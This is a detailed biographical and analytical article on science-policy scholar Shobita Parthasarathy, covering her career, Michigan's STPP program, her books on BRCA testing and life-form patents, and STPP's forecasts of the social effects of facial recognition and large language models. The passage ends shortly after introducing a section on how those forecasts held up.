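# Shobita Parthasarathy: career, books and work on artificial intelligence

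## Training, career and the Michigan program

Shobita Parthasarathy is an Indian American scholar of science and technology policy. She teaches at the University of Michigan's Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy and directs its Science, Technology, and Public Policy program (STPP). She has written two books, one on genetic testing for breast cancer and one on patents on living things, and in the 2020s she has turned increasingly to artificial intelligence (AI).

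Her field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how society, politics and history shape science and technology, and how science and technology shape them in turn. For example, the engineers of a computer program that ranks job applicants will want to know how well its rankings predict performance at work. An STS scholar will also ask who decided what a good employee looks like, whose past careers the program learned from, why a manager trusts the score, and whether a rejected applicant can challenge it. "Humans with biases built the machine," Molly Kleinman, STPP's managing director, said in the Ford School of Public Policy's *A program like no other* (2022), though vendors often promise that such tools remove human bias from hiring. The software also changes how people apply for jobs, since applicants who know it will read their résumés begin to write for it.

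The label "sociologist of science" loosely describes Parthasarathy's subject, but not her training. Her doctorate is in science and technology studies (STS), with a minor in government, according to the University of Michigan's *Shobita Parthasarathy* profile, and her main post is in a policy school. But STS grew partly out of sociology, and sociologists of science share her central concern with how institutions decide whose knowledge counts. Her second book won a prize from the American Sociological Association, and she supervises doctoral students in Michigan's sociology department, among others.

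### From biology to policy

Parthasarathy became interested in politics before biology. In *Shaping science, technology debates*, a 2018 interview with India Empire, she traced her interest to a month at Georgetown University during high school, in a program where students met policymakers and debated policy. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Shobita Parthasarathy named president-elect of global social studies of science body* that she earned a bachelor's degree in biology at the University of Chicago and also completed the degree requirements in public policy. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, was under way at the time. She wondered what rules people would need to cope with the new knowledge, but nobody around her seemed to study that. The usual careers for biology graduates did not appeal to her.

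After college, Parthasarathy went to work in Washington, first for the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on scientific questions, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. President Bill Clinton had set up the committee in the mid-1990s to uncover the experiments that government-backed researchers had carried out on people during the Cold War, and to judge what research on human subjects should look like now. At the committee, she told the Ford School of Public Policy, she "observed the politics of science for the first time." The researchers in those experiments had been respected professionals at respected institutions, but their standing had done little to protect their subjects. Early in her career she also worked at RAND's Critical Technologies Institute, a research center that served the White House science office, and at the Center for Science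 in the Public Interest, a consumer group best known for its campaigns on food and health.

She expected to return to government after graduate school. But while earning a master's degree and a PhD in STS at Cornell, she found that she liked research and that too little of it existed on the questions she cared about. Her 2003 thesis compared genetic testing for breast cancer in the United States and Britain, and became the basis of her first book. Comparing two countries has remained her usual method. If the same scientific discovery leads to different services in different places, biology alone cannot explain the difference, so the researcher has to look at politics and institutions.

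According to the University of Michigan, Parthasarathy held postdoctoral fellowships after Cornell at Northwestern University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Cambridge. In 2005 she saw an advertisement for a post at Michigan that involved creating a science and technology policy program, and she applied. She started as an assistant professor, was an associate professor by September 2016, and became a full professor in 2018. She also holds a professorship in women's and gender studies, which the university has listed as a courtesy appointment, meaning that her primary appointment remains at the Ford School.

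### The Science, Technology, and Public Policy program

STPP began with James Duderstadt, president of the University of Michigan from 1988 to 1996. He wanted the university to be more visible in science policy and its scientists and engineers to be more effective in it. In 2005, with the provost's help, he convened a task force, which recommended hiring one senior and one junior professor to start a program at the Ford School. The provost funded both positions, but the university hired only the junior professor, Parthasarathy. She had to build and run a research center in her first year as an assistant professor, a job universities normally give to tenured faculty, and later said she had been "so naïve."

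In *Science, Technology, and Public Policy program announces new director, welcomes applications* (2016), the Ford School of Public Policy named Parthasarathy and Duderstadt as joint founders of the program (STPP) in 2006 and credited the Dow Family Foundation with the first funding. Parthasarathy also calls herself a co-founder. She has said that no other school of public policy had a broad program in science and technology at the time. That claim depends on the word "broad", because Harvard's Kennedy School had housed a research program with the same name since the 1970s. Parthasarathy directed STPP from 2006 to 2011. Carl Simon, another Michigan professor, led it for several years before stepping down in 2016, and Parthasarathy has been director again since then.

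Teaching is the oldest part of STPP's work. Since 2006 it has offered a graduate certificate that students earn alongside their main degree. The certificate is open to master's and doctoral students from any field, such as nuclear engineering, public health or law, and requires no background in science or policy. STPP's *Graduate certificate* lists a requirement of 12 credit hours, with two core courses and two electives; in 2016 the requirement was five courses, three of them core. Students learn how science policy is made, how to analyze it, and how to explain technical ideas to people outside their field.

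The Ford School reported roughly 25 certificate students a year in 2016 and roughly 80 enrolled in 2022. The program may have been about the same size in both years, since the first figure appears to be a yearly cohort and the second counts everyone enrolled at once, including doctoral students who stay for years. More recently, STPP created a concentration for students in the master's program in public policy, who can now have STPP named on their diploma without taking the certificate. In March 2025 it opened the certificate to Michigan's postdoctoral researchers. Parthasarathy also offers a free online course on justice and equity in technology policy.

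STPP's *People* lists a small core team of four: the director, a managing director, an education manager and a partnerships coordinator. The program also has 50 faculty affiliates from 16 programs across the university, and a board of former students has advised its leadership since 2020. One early graduate, Max Bronstein, was working on health innovation at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2022.

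The program's research became more prominent in the years after Parthasarathy's return. In 2021 it received $400,000 from the Ford Foundation (which is unrelated to the Ford School) and $165,000 from the Sloan Foundation to study large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can produce, summarize and translate language. The study was part of the Technology Assessment Project, STPP's series of reports on the likely effects of new technologies, which has since covered advanced nuclear reactors. The Ford School of Public Policy's *STPP* page also lists a set of policy briefs on new policing technologies and a university grant for research on making AI more equitable, both from 2024.

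Some of STPP's work is local. Kleinman has described partnerships on flooding in Detroit and on what hiring algorithms do to people with disabilities. She says community groups bring their knowledge of a problem into policymaking, and STPP helps them argue their case. The program openly departs from the usual idea of a university research center as a neutral supplier of evidence. Its mission statement, in *Science & technology for the public good*, commits it to "social equity and justice" in how people develop and govern technology. Equity here means a fair distribution of a technology's benefits and harms, and of the power to decide about it, with attention to groups already at a disadvantage. STPP's reports start from that commitment, which determines the questions the researchers ask first, though evidence still has to support their answers.

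STPP has hosted postdoctoral fellows and visiting scholars on topics such as ethics in engineering education and patient advocacy. Its newest fellowship, the Michigan Science, Technology, and Public Policy Fellowship, places scientists and technologists with doctorates in the state's nonpartisan Legislative Service Bureau, with the first due to start in summer 2026, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *STPP* (2026). Fellows work on long projects and answer urgent questions from lawmakers. Both parties in the legislature and all seven of Michigan's public universities that grant doctorates in science and engineering backed the plan, according to the Ford School's *STPP to establish Michigan science and technology fellowship*.

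This scheme is in some tension with its director's scholarship. One of the two themes of Parthasarathy's research is that calling a public problem "technical" can push ethical, social and environmental concerns out of the discussion. Placing more scientists with lawmakers could strengthen that habit, or weaken it if the fellows know enough about the politics of expertise to tell a legislator when a question is not for scientists to settle. The certificate tries to teach this, but a fellow recruited from a laboratory elsewhere may never have taken it.

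### Honors and public roles

Parthasarathy's best-known academic honor is the 2018 Robert K. Merton award, which the American Sociological Association gave to *Patent Politics*, her book on patents in the United States and Europe. According to her official biographies, her first book, *Building Genetic Medicine*, influenced the Supreme Court's 2013 decision against patents on human genes.

In July 2021 Parthasarathy testified before Congress on equity in energy innovation. The biography that the U.S. House of Representatives published for the hearing lists research fellowships from the American Council of Learned Societies, the American Bar Foundation, the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars and, in Germany, the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property, Competition, and Tax Law. It also lists research funding from the U.S. National Science Foundation and Britain's Wellcome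 Trust. She was then a nonresident fellow of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington digital rights group, and an adviser to the Detroit Community Technology Project. By May 2022, according to the Ford School, she had appeared before Congress twice to discuss research funding, intellectual property and equity.

She has also advised bodies that had to decide on the technologies she studies, including the European Patent Office, the US Government Accountability Office, the Austrian Genome Research Program and a committee on genetics that reported to the US health secretary. She sits on the international scientific board of ANSES, the French risk assessment agency.

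Parthasarathy puts a good deal of effort into reaching people who don't read STS journals. She and Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London, host *The Received Wisdom*, a podcast about how to develop and govern science and technology. Its recurring questions include whether robots are racist, whether governments should regulate gene editing, and whether scientific research makes the world more unequal. In *About Shobita*, she lists her term as a columnist for the journal *Science* as 2025 to 2027.

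In July 2025 she joined the Standing Committee on Advancing Science Communication at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, where she had worked after college. The committee dates from 2016 and promotes ethical, evidence-based communication about science. Most of the 17 people listed in the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Advancing Science Communication* roster study or practice communication, public opinion or public health. Parthasarathy told the Ford School of Public Policy, in *Prestigious National Academies committee appoints Parthasarathy* (2025), that she wanted to help scientists and engineers build fairer relationships with the communities they mean to serve, and to find policies that would make science and technology "more trustworthy."

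Parthasarathy spent the 2025–26 academic year on sabbatical as a Member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, which hosts about 200 visiting scholars a year. Under the sociologist Alondra Nelson, 20 Members worked on the School of Social Science's theme for the year, "Digital (In)Equality," which included questions such as how biased algorithms relate to wider digital inequality. STPP announced in *Shobita Parthasarathy selected as an Institute for Advanced Study Scholar* (2025) that she planned to continue her AI research there and complete a third book. The book is about "inclusive innovation," the attempt to reduce poverty and inequality through new products and markets, and follows efforts to improve sanitation and menstrual health in India. She was still completing it when she wrote her candidate statement for a professional election in the summer of 2026.

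That election was for president-elect of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), the international association of STS researchers, founded in 1975. Parthasarathy had belonged to it since graduate school, when she represented students on its council, started an email list for them and helped create a student section. She returned to the council from 2014 to 2017 and has served on the editorial boards of two of the field's journals. According to 4S (2026), the only other candidate was Gwen Ottinger of Drexel University, who studies science and environmental justice. Both candidates promised to bring STS further into public debate.

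Parthasarathy won the election to lead the Society for Social Studies of Science. According to the Ford School's 2026 announcement of the result, her three-year term consists of one year as president-elect, starting in October 2026, and two as president, from 2027 to 2029. As of late 2026, she is president-elect while remaining a professor at Michigan and director of STPP. She named "how to manage AI" and the decline of trust in experts among the questions she wants the field to help answer.

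## Two books on how politics shapes biotechnology

Each of Parthasarathy's two books compares how two political systems handle the same biotechnology. *Building Genetic Medicine* (2007) expanded her thesis on American and British testing for breast cancer genes. *Patent Politics* (2017) compared how the United States and Europe decide whether anyone may hold a patent on an animal, a plant, a human gene or embryonic stem cells. Myriad Genetics, a Salt Lake City company that patented the two genes examined in the cancer test, appears in both books.

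### What a BRCA test tells a patient

Everyone has the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, and some inherited mutations in them sharply raise the risk of cancer. According to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), an average American woman has a 12 to 13 percent risk of developing breast cancer. For a woman with certain mutations, the risk is 50 to 80 percent, and her risk of ovarian cancer is 20 to 50 percent. A BRCA test checks the two genes for such mutations, usually using a blood sample, but cannot show whether a woman has cancer now.

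A woman who learns that she has a harmful mutation may decide to have healthy breasts or ovaries removed, or to take preventive drugs. If she already has cancer, the result can help her doctors choose a chemotherapy. A negative result offers limited reassurance, because most women who get breast cancer have no BRCA mutation and a test can miss one. The plaintiffs in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. United States Patent & Trademark Office* (2010), the trial stage of the Supreme Court case, cited a study of breast cancer patients from high-risk families whose Myriad tests were negative. Twelve percent of these patients carried large deletions or duplications in one of the BRCA genes.

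Sometimes the laboratory finds a genetic change whose effect nobody yet knows. Myriad told Runi Limary, who had an aggressive breast cancer, that she had a "genetic variant of uncertain significance." Her case appears in *Plaintiffs' Rule 56.1 Statement of Material Facts* (2009), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed for the patients, doctors and scientists who sued Myriad.

### One test in two health systems

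American women could at first choose among several testing laboratories. One at the University of Pennsylvania screened about 500 women a year from 1996, and OncorMed sold a cheaper test than Myriad's. Myriad then used its patents to remove competitors. In 1998 it bought OncorMed's patents and testing services and sued the University of Pennsylvania. In 2000 a Yale laboratory stopped testing after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Myriad offered some geneticists a license, but only for tests of up to four mutations in patients of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. Harry Ostrer of New York University turned it down because he considered it too narrow for meaningful testing.

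Myriad, the only remaining seller, charged more than $3,000 for a test. In 2008 it spent $32 million providing tests and took in $222 million. Lisbeth Ceriani, a single mother with cancer in both breasts, went untested because Myriad would not accept her public insurance and she could not pay the full price. The company responded that insurers covered 90 percent of its tests, paying more than 90 percent of the cost, and that it tested some poor and uninsured patients for free.

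In Britain, the National Health Service (NHS) ran the laboratory analysis and genetic counseling as a single program, which it regarded as preventive care that might save money. Clinic staff first took a woman's family history of cancer, and she could have the laboratory analysis only if that history suggested an inherited mutation. In the United States, a woman could have the test whatever her family history, if her doctor would order it and she or her insurer paid.

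Parthasarathy argues that these were different technologies, though they drew on the same science. She uses "architecture" to mean a technology's whole arrangement of laboratory work, counseling, eligibility rules and payment, and "toolkit" to mean the national habits and institutions from which a country builds that arrangement. The American architecture made women consumers, who decided for themselves what to buy and what to do about the results. The British one made them patients with an equal claim on a public service, and specialists decided whether each woman's risk was high enough for a test.

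The difference even affected what it meant to be ill. Critics worried at the time that genetic testing would create a class of healthy people who considered themselves already sick, or "pre-symptomatically ill". According to the University of Michigan's *New analysis on two countries' models to tackle genetic testing* (2007), Parthasarathy attributed that idea mainly to how testing systems are built, and much less to genetics itself or popular excitement about it.

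Patients never received the laboratory analysis on its own. Who got a result, and who explained it to them, depended on how the rest of the testing was arranged, so a designer who ignores those arrangements will misjudge how the test affects people. A molecular biologist might object that laboratories in both countries analyzed the same genes, and that everything else in the comparison is health care. This disagreement is partly about what "technology" means.

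The book's evidence comes largely from Parthasarathy's interviews with more than 100 people involved in developing the test in the two countries. The trial court listed research scientists, officials at research institutions and patent offices, health professionals, bioethicists and journalists as examples. These people can explain why a service took the form it did, but they know less directly what it was like to use one, which matters because the book makes claims about the roles of patients.

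Myriad's attempt to sell its test in Britain gave Parthasarathy something close to an experiment, since the company took a service built for one country into another. British scientists, health-care providers and patients rejected the test, and Myriad had to withdraw. By her account, the company had not expected such hostility to the commercialization of research or such strong support for equal access to care through the NHS.

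Michael Stratton's team at the Institute of Cancer Research in London had worked with Myriad on the search for BRCA2, but ended the collaboration when Stratton learned that the company planned to patent the gene. His group published its discovery in *Nature* in December 1995, the day after Myriad filed for its patents. British geneticists therefore had a specific grievance against Myriad as well as a general political outlook, and it is impossible to tell from this episode alone which mattered more.

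Britain was not unusual in refusing. Van Zimmeren, Nicol and colleagues found in *The BRCA patent controversies* that Myriad built a service monopoly in the United States but never became as dominant in any other jurisdiction. Ontario's public health plan ignored the patent and provided testing at a third of Myriad's price.

### The Supreme Court and the human gene

The ACLU sued Myriad and the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2009, arguing that genes are products of nature, which cannot be patented under American law. The trial court agreed in 2010. An appeals court sided with Myriad twice, and the three judges each gave different reasons in the 2012 decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc*, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 on June 13, 2013, that isolating a natural stretch of DNA from the rest of the genome does not make it an invention.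 The justices reasoned that Myriad had found the genes but had not created or altered the information in them.

The company could still patent complementary DNA (cDNA), a synthetic form of DNA that leaves out the stretches of a gene that do not code for protein. The court held that cDNA can be patented because it does not occur naturally. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc* (2013) pointed out that the court did not rule on patents on methods, on new applications of knowledge about the genes, or on DNA whose natural sequence someone has altered.

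Competitors began selling BRCA tests soon after the ruling, and Myriad sued them over patent claims it believed had survived. Pharmacogenomics Reporter (2014) listed LabCorp, Quest Diagnostics, GeneDx and InVitae among the defendants. In March 2014 the US District Court for the District of Utah let another rival, Ambry Genetics, go on selling its test while the case continued (*Memorandum Decision and Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2014).

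The University of Michigan has said that the findings of Parthasarathy's book "helped to inform" the Supreme Court case. According to court papers, the plaintiffs put her forward as an expert on the history of human genetic testing and research. The trial judge repeatedly cited her written declaration for background on the international race to find the genes, the rise in federal money for breast cancer research, and Myriad's dealings with OncorMed. Some of this history was awkward for Myriad. She cited an analysis estimating that the US government provided a third of the funding for identifying BRCA1, and she reported a consensus among scientists that Stratton's group had sequenced BRCA2 first.

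Her larger argument had less success in court. "My book provides a picture of how gene patenting works in practice," she said in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Shobita Parthasarathy's book, Building Genetic Medicine* (2012), adding that it cast doubt on whether patents are a necessary incentive for research. The trial judge noted sharp disagreement over whether Myriad's patents had helped or harmed testing and research, but declined to resolve it and decided the case on the legal status of isolated DNA. The Supreme Court cited the factual section of the trial court's opinion for basic genetics and did not mention her in its own account of the facts. Her research supplied part of the factual record, but nothing in the courts' reasoning suggests that it changed the result.

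Parthasarathy wanted a wider debate than the lawsuit could provide. Days before the Supreme Court hearing, she wrote in *Implications loom large in human gene patent case before US Supreme Court* (2013) that the case was "only one out of many controversies" over patents on life forms, essential medicines and information technology. She hoped it had started a discussion of how the patent system serves the public interest, later the subject of her second book.

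### Moral objections in two patent systems

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Parthasarathy argues that officials in the United States have long treated granting a patent as a technical matter of whether the invention is new and useful. They leave a patent's effects on society to the market or to other branches of government. European institutions have been more willing to treat a patent as an act of government with moral and economic consequences, for which the patent system bears some responsibility.

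She traces the difference back two centuries. Rebekah Simon (2019) describes the main steps in *Rights to Life?*, a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*. Early European systems adopted a French rule against patents that offend *ordre public*, meaning public policy or morality, and a German rule that let governments force patent holders to license inventions they withheld or charged too much for. American law also had a moral test after an 1817 case about water pumps, but it excluded only "pernicious, frivolous, or worthless" inventions and later fell out of use. In 1914 a member of the US Patent Law Association told Congress that rational businesses do not suppress their own patented inventions, and that industrialists and their lawyers were the right experts on the system.

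Harvard sought a patent on the OncoMouse in both systems. In the early 1980s Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart at Harvard inserted a cancer-promoting gene into mice, which then readily developed tumors and were useful for cancer research. The US patent office announced in 1987 that it considered nonhuman animals patentable, and in April 1988 it granted Harvard a patent that covered any nonhuman mammal altered in this way. Animal protection groups and farmers challenged the office's policy in court. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that they had no standing to sue, so it did not consider their objections to patents on animals.

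Harvard applied to the European Patent Office (EPO) for a patent in 1985, and the examiners refused it in 1989, mainly because European law does not allow patents on "animal varieties". They also thought patent law was a poor tool for settling the moral question. In 1990 the EPO's board of appeal disagreed and told them to weigh the animals' suffering and possible risks to the environment against the invention's usefulness to people. The examiners found that the benefit to cancer research was greater and granted the patent in 1992. Opponents then filed formal objections, as anyone may under European procedure. The EPO narrowed the patent to rodents in 2001 and to mice in 2004, a year before it would have expired.

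Harvard got its patent in both the United States and Europe, but the two differed in who could object and on what grounds. Objections in Europe also narrowed the patent.

The gap between the US and Europe was wider for human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. The US office granted the University of Wisconsin several patents on them. Opponents had to argue that earlier research had made the cells obvious or already known. They won at first, but the university later recovered part of what it had lost. Opponents also complained that the patents slowed research and diverted public research money into license fees, but these complaints were secondary because the office had little room to consider them. When the EPO granted a stem cell patent to the University of Edinburgh, opponents could argue directly that it was immoral. Hundreds of citizens joined them, the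 European Parliament rebuked the EPO, and the office's opposition division ruled against patents on such cells.

### The expertise barrier

The American opponents faced an "expertise barrier," a term Parthasarathy (2010) had used in *Breaking the expertise barrier*, an article published between the two books. It refers to whatever "blocks those lacking specialized knowledge from full participation" in decisions about science and technology. The barrier can exclude critics even when nobody bans them. If a patent office hears only arguments about novelty and prior research, a farmer who expects to pay more for seed can't make her objection count, however well she understands her own business. Patent lawyers then look like the natural experts, and their dominance makes the narrow questions look like the only sensible ones.

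Parthasarathy identified four ways for activists to get past the barrier. They can deploy established expertise, introduce new kinds of facts, introduce new policymaking logics, or attack bureaucratic rules. The Myriad lawsuit combined the first two. The ACLU recruited the Nobel laureate John Sulston and more than a dozen other specialists, including Parthasarathy, to provide expertise in genetics and history. It also presented the court with the experiences of women who could not afford a test or get a second opinion. European campaigners pressed for a new policymaking logic by bringing morality into decisions on stem cells. The groups that challenged the American policy on animal patents attacked a rule, and their defeat shows how much can depend on whether a court recognizes the challengers' right to sue.

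Recruiting experts can also leave the barrier in place. Simon notes that the ACLU's side argued before the Supreme Court that genes are products of nature, knowing that the justices would not decide the case on moral grounds. The plaintiffs won, but future critics of patents still have to find a technical reason. The barrier is also useful, because an examiner who must judge whether a chemical is new needs to know chemistry, and a patent office open to every moral objection could become slow and unpredictable, as Europe's 19-year case over one mouse suggests. Parthasarathy answers that the American system also has a moral and political outlook, one that favors markets and inventors, and that calling the system technical only avoids the need to defend that outlook.

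### How much two cases can explain

Reviewers have praised the comparisons. One wrote in the *American Journal of Sociology* that *Patent Politics* "very convincingly debunks presumed universals", and a reviewer of the first book in *Metascience* called it "much more of a page-turner than many, many academic books." Both quotes come from selections on Parthasarathy's own website, which probably favor praise. Simon's longer review is also favorable, particularly about the use of early patent law to explain modern disputes.

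But comparing two cases is a weak way to prove a cause. Britain and the United States differ in who pays for health care, how doctors earn their living, how readily people sue, and much else, so several explanations will fit the same facts. For patents, the law is a simpler possible explanation than political culture, the shared expectations about who should decide and what counts as a good reason. The European Patent Convention forbids patents on inventions whose use would offend morality, and the American statute has no such clause, so European officials may discuss morality because the law requires it. The OncoMouse case gives this some support, since the first examiners tried to avoid the subject and the board of appeal required them to apply the clause.

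*Patent Politics* gives two answers. The first is that legislators wrote those texts, and Parthasarathy's history of the eighteenth, nineteenth and early twentieth centuries is meant to show why Europeans wanted such rules and Americans successfully opposed them. The second is that she follows four kinds of life form through each system, so the pattern does not depend on one unusual lawsuit. The first answer is stronger, because four disputes before the same two patent offices, under the same two bodies of law, are hardly independent of one another. They support her description of the pattern more than her explanation of it.

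Canada is a useful third country to compare. Its patent law defines an invention in nearly the same words as the American statute, yet in 2002 its Supreme Court refused Harvard a patent on the mouse itself. That is evidence against the idea that the wording alone determines the outcome. But the vote was 5–4, so one judge could have reversed a result that a scholar might later attribute to Canadian political culture.

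The cases are also connected. A reviewer for H-Sci-Med-Tech wrote that the American and European patent systems "certainly did not evolve in glorious isolation." Companies file for patents in both places, and campaigners and lawyers borrow one another's arguments. These connections make any lasting difference more striking. Parthasarathy's best example is Myriad's failure in Britain, where an American model did not take hold despite the money and patents behind it.

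The results also fit the contrast less well than the arguments do. A reviewer for STAT summed up *Patent Politics* by saying that the United States patents far more life forms than the European Union. But since 2013 American law has excluded isolated human genes from patenting, while a 1998 European directive allows patents on them even when they are identical to the natural gene. Myriad's European patents also ran into trouble for largely technical reasons. The EPO revoked one in 2004 because of errors in the gene sequence that the company had first filed, and later restored it in a narrower form. Simon credits the dispute with leading the EPO to consider the social and economic effects of patents, but in 2007 an EPO appeal board declined to treat such effects as grounds for refusing a BRCA1 patent.

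Parthasarathy can reply that she is studying which voices and values count in each system, and that neither system has to produce the stricter rule every time. Read this way, the book holds up well, since European opponents of Myriad could at least raise a moral objection with the patent office and get a ruling on it. But this reading also makes political culture a poor guide to who will win. Someone relying on it in 1985 would probably have expected Europe to reject the OncoMouse patent.

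## Anticipating the effects of large language models

Parthasarathy's books explain how societies dealt with technologies that already existed. Around 2020, she and her colleagues at STPP began using the same kind of history to look ahead, through the Technology Assessment Project (TAP), which she directs. STPP's work on AI began with TAP, which has also covered other subjects, such as COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy.

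TAP's first report, *Cameras in the Classroom* (Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020), examined the likely effects of schools using facial recognition to spot intruders, take attendance or charge for lunch. The team chose schools because few had installed the technology yet and because children are especially vulnerable to it. They compared it with 11 older cases, including metal detectors, breathalyzers, stop-and-frisk policing and India's national biometric identity system. One of the closest matches was in British secondary schools, which had installed closed-circuit cameras for security and then used them mostly to monitor pupils' behavior. The team expected facial recognition to spread to new uses in the same way, and to misidentify students of color more often than white students. They recommended a ban, and added 15 recommendations for governments and schools that went ahead anyway.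 According to the University of Michigan's *Facial Recognition in Schools*, New York's technology office cited the report in a 2023 study, and the state then banned the technology in schools.

### Reasoning from older technologies

Anticipatory governance means working out a technology's likely social effects before people use it widely, and shaping its design and rules accordingly. Researchers have tried to do this with scenario planning, public deliberation, and programs in which scientists are asked to reflect on their choices as they work in the laboratory. TAP's 2020 report describes the idea without using the term. Its 2022 report on large language models (LLMs) uses the term, in quotation marks, for such methods in general. TAP calls its own method the analogical case study.

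The method rests on a claim from STS that technologies follow social patterns. Galligan and colleagues took one example from Parthasarathy's first book, the tendency of companies in the competitive American health care market to favor technical novelty over usefulness to patients. If such patterns persist, a new technology should cause some of the same problems as older ones.

A TAP team begins by describing the new technology, including who makes it and who pays for it. The team then looks for older technologies that resemble the new one in form, function or impact, and studies their histories for patterns in who benefited, who suffered, who objected and what governments did. It uses those patterns to anticipate the new technology's effects and recommends policies that might prevent similar harm.

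The work is iterative. The LLM team started in May 2021 by training its members in the history and sociology of technology, and read some speculative fiction to help them think more imaginatively. They drew up a list of cases, presented their findings to one another, thought again about LLMs and drew up another list. They stopped after dozens of cases, when they believed they had run out of effects they could anticipate.

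In *What's in the Chatterbox?*, Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues (2022) began their forecast about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run large language models, by describing what these buildings consume. A medium-sized one can use 360,000 gallons of water a day, which is between 2 and 3 percent of the consumption of Ann Arbor, a city of nearly 130,000 people.

The team used American highways as an example of an older technology that also needed a great deal of land. In the mid-twentieth century, city planners used federal highway money to clear neighborhoods they considered blighted, often Black and immigrant neighborhoods that had gone without investment for decades. The new roads mainly served white suburban commuters, while people along the route lost homes and businesses or stayed and lived beside the traffic. The report's summary gives the number displaced in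 the 1960s as more than 30,000 "Black and immigrant families per year." Its main text gives about 32,400 families a year in the early 1960s and does not divide them by race, so the summary probably overstates how many were Black or immigrant.

The team concluded from this that builders look for cheap land, that land is cheap where people have little money or influence, and that those people then bear the burdens of projects that mostly benefit others. They found the same pattern in Brazil's Tucuruí dam, which displaced more than 25,000 people. They expected technology companies to likewise build data centers for LLMs in poorer places, pushing some residents out and leaving the rest with scarcer water, higher utility bills and exhaust from diesel generators.

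More than a dozen US states had passed laws against interfering with "critical infrastructure", and companies and police could use these laws against people protesting oil and gas pipelines. The team also expected data centers to acquire this status and their opponents to face the same treatment. It recommended that the environmental assessment of any new data center cover local utility prices, harm to marginalized communities, the mining of minerals for the hardware, and climate change.

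Comparing data centers to highways works better for showing who bears the burden than for showing displacement. A highway has to run through some places to connect others, and planners could force owners to sell, whereas a data center can often go on farmland or a disused industrial site. Okerlund and colleagues also had more direct evidence from Quincy, a small town in Washington State, where data centers belonging to Microsoft and Yahoo used 41.8 million watts of power, compared with 9.5 million for all the homes and small businesses.

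### *What's in the Chatterbox?*

Johanna Okerlund, a postdoctoral researcher in human-computer interaction, wrote the LLM report with Kleinman, Parthasarathy and four current or former students. STPP published it in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had never heard of LLMs. The team predicted six broad effects. They expected three of these to come from building the models, including environmental injustice caused by data centers.

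The team also anticipated a growing demand for data. Their main analogy here was genetics, because one person's DNA also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to a test. The Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona, gave researchers DNA for diabetes research and sued after other scientists used it to study mental illness and the tribe's origins. Text can similarly expose other people, so the team thought individual consent would no longer be enough. They also worried that developers trying to make their models less biased would collect text from marginalized communities unethically.

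Okerlund and colleagues also expected developers to try to make LLMs seem normal. Farmers had called the early automobile a "devil wagon," but carmakers won many of them over by promoting its engine as a source of power for shelling corn and shearing sheep. Okerlund and colleagues expected LLM companies to stress flexibility in the same way, to get their products into trusted institutions quickly, and to blame users when something went wrong, as Boeing first blamed the pilots when a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018.

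The other three effects concern the use of LLMs. The team expected LLMs to reinforce inequality, as the spirometer does. This device measures lung function, and its software has long assumed that Black people naturally have weaker lungs, so a Black patient may have to be sicker than a white one to qualify for treatment. Few of the professionals who use it know about the assumption. An LLM that summarizes medical research could likewise pass on old prejudices without users noticing.

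The prediction about how LLMs would affect work was based on genetic counseling. After companies began selling genetic tests directly to the public, counselors kept their jobs but handled more of the complex and distressing cases. LLMs would likewise take over routine tasks and leave people the harder ones.

For the sixth effect, social fragmentation, the team drew on the example of cable news, which gave Americans with different politics different pictures of the world. LLMs could tailor information even more closely. The team also predicted an arms race between students who used LLMs to write papers and teachers who tried to catch them. This soon came true, and Turnitin, the plagiarism-detection company discussed in the report, released a detector for AI writing in April 2023.

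Some of the forecasts are hopeful. Deaf people and immigrants might no longer have to share private matters with an interpreter, though the company behind the software would still receive the information. Activists could use LLMs to follow technical disputes, which would help them overcome what Parthasarathy calls the expertise barrier. AIDS activists faced this barrier in the 1980s, when they had to teach themselves immunology before they could change how scientists tested drugs.

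A separate chapter covers one profession, scientific research. Okerlund and colleagues expected academic publishers to build their own LLMs from the journal articles they own and use them to keep universities subscribing. Scientists might respond with free alternatives, but Myriad's history suggested that this would be hard. After the company lost its monopoly on BRCA testing in 2013, it still had a private database of what particular mutations meant, and scientists who tried to build a public one had to rely on volunteers for results. The team also expected LLMs to make poor peer reviewers, because a model trained on old papers would tend to undervalue new ideas.

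Publishers have since sold access to their texts, which the team had considered less likely. Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, announced such a deal with Microsoft in 2024.

The most important recommendation was that the US government should evaluate and approve LLMs, perhaps through the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Regulators would look at how developers assembled the training text, how well the model worked for marginalized groups, and how secure and open it was. They would also examine apps that use LLMs, more strictly in areas such as criminal justice and patient care. Other proposals included a guaranteed basic income and universal health care to cushion job losses.

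A code of conduct for developers called for opening training data to scrutiny, letting authors withdraw their texts, labeling what the models write, and designing each LLM for a specific purpose. The industry has mostly built general-purpose models instead. The code also advised against treating LLMs as "a source of intelligence," on the grounds that what they know about the world is "coincidental." That advice is outdated now that people use LLMs for programming and mathematical research.

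The team said scientists should disclose when they use LLMs to analyze text and should not leave peer review to the models. It also wanted the National Science Foundation to support a model trained on publicly available research from many fields.

### Four forecasts after ChatGPT

In a 2024 conference abstract, *Using historical cases to shape public and policy discussion about emerging technologies*, Parthasarathy wrote that TAP had been able "to accurately predict many of the impacts" of the technologies it studied. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of its LLM forecasts but not others.

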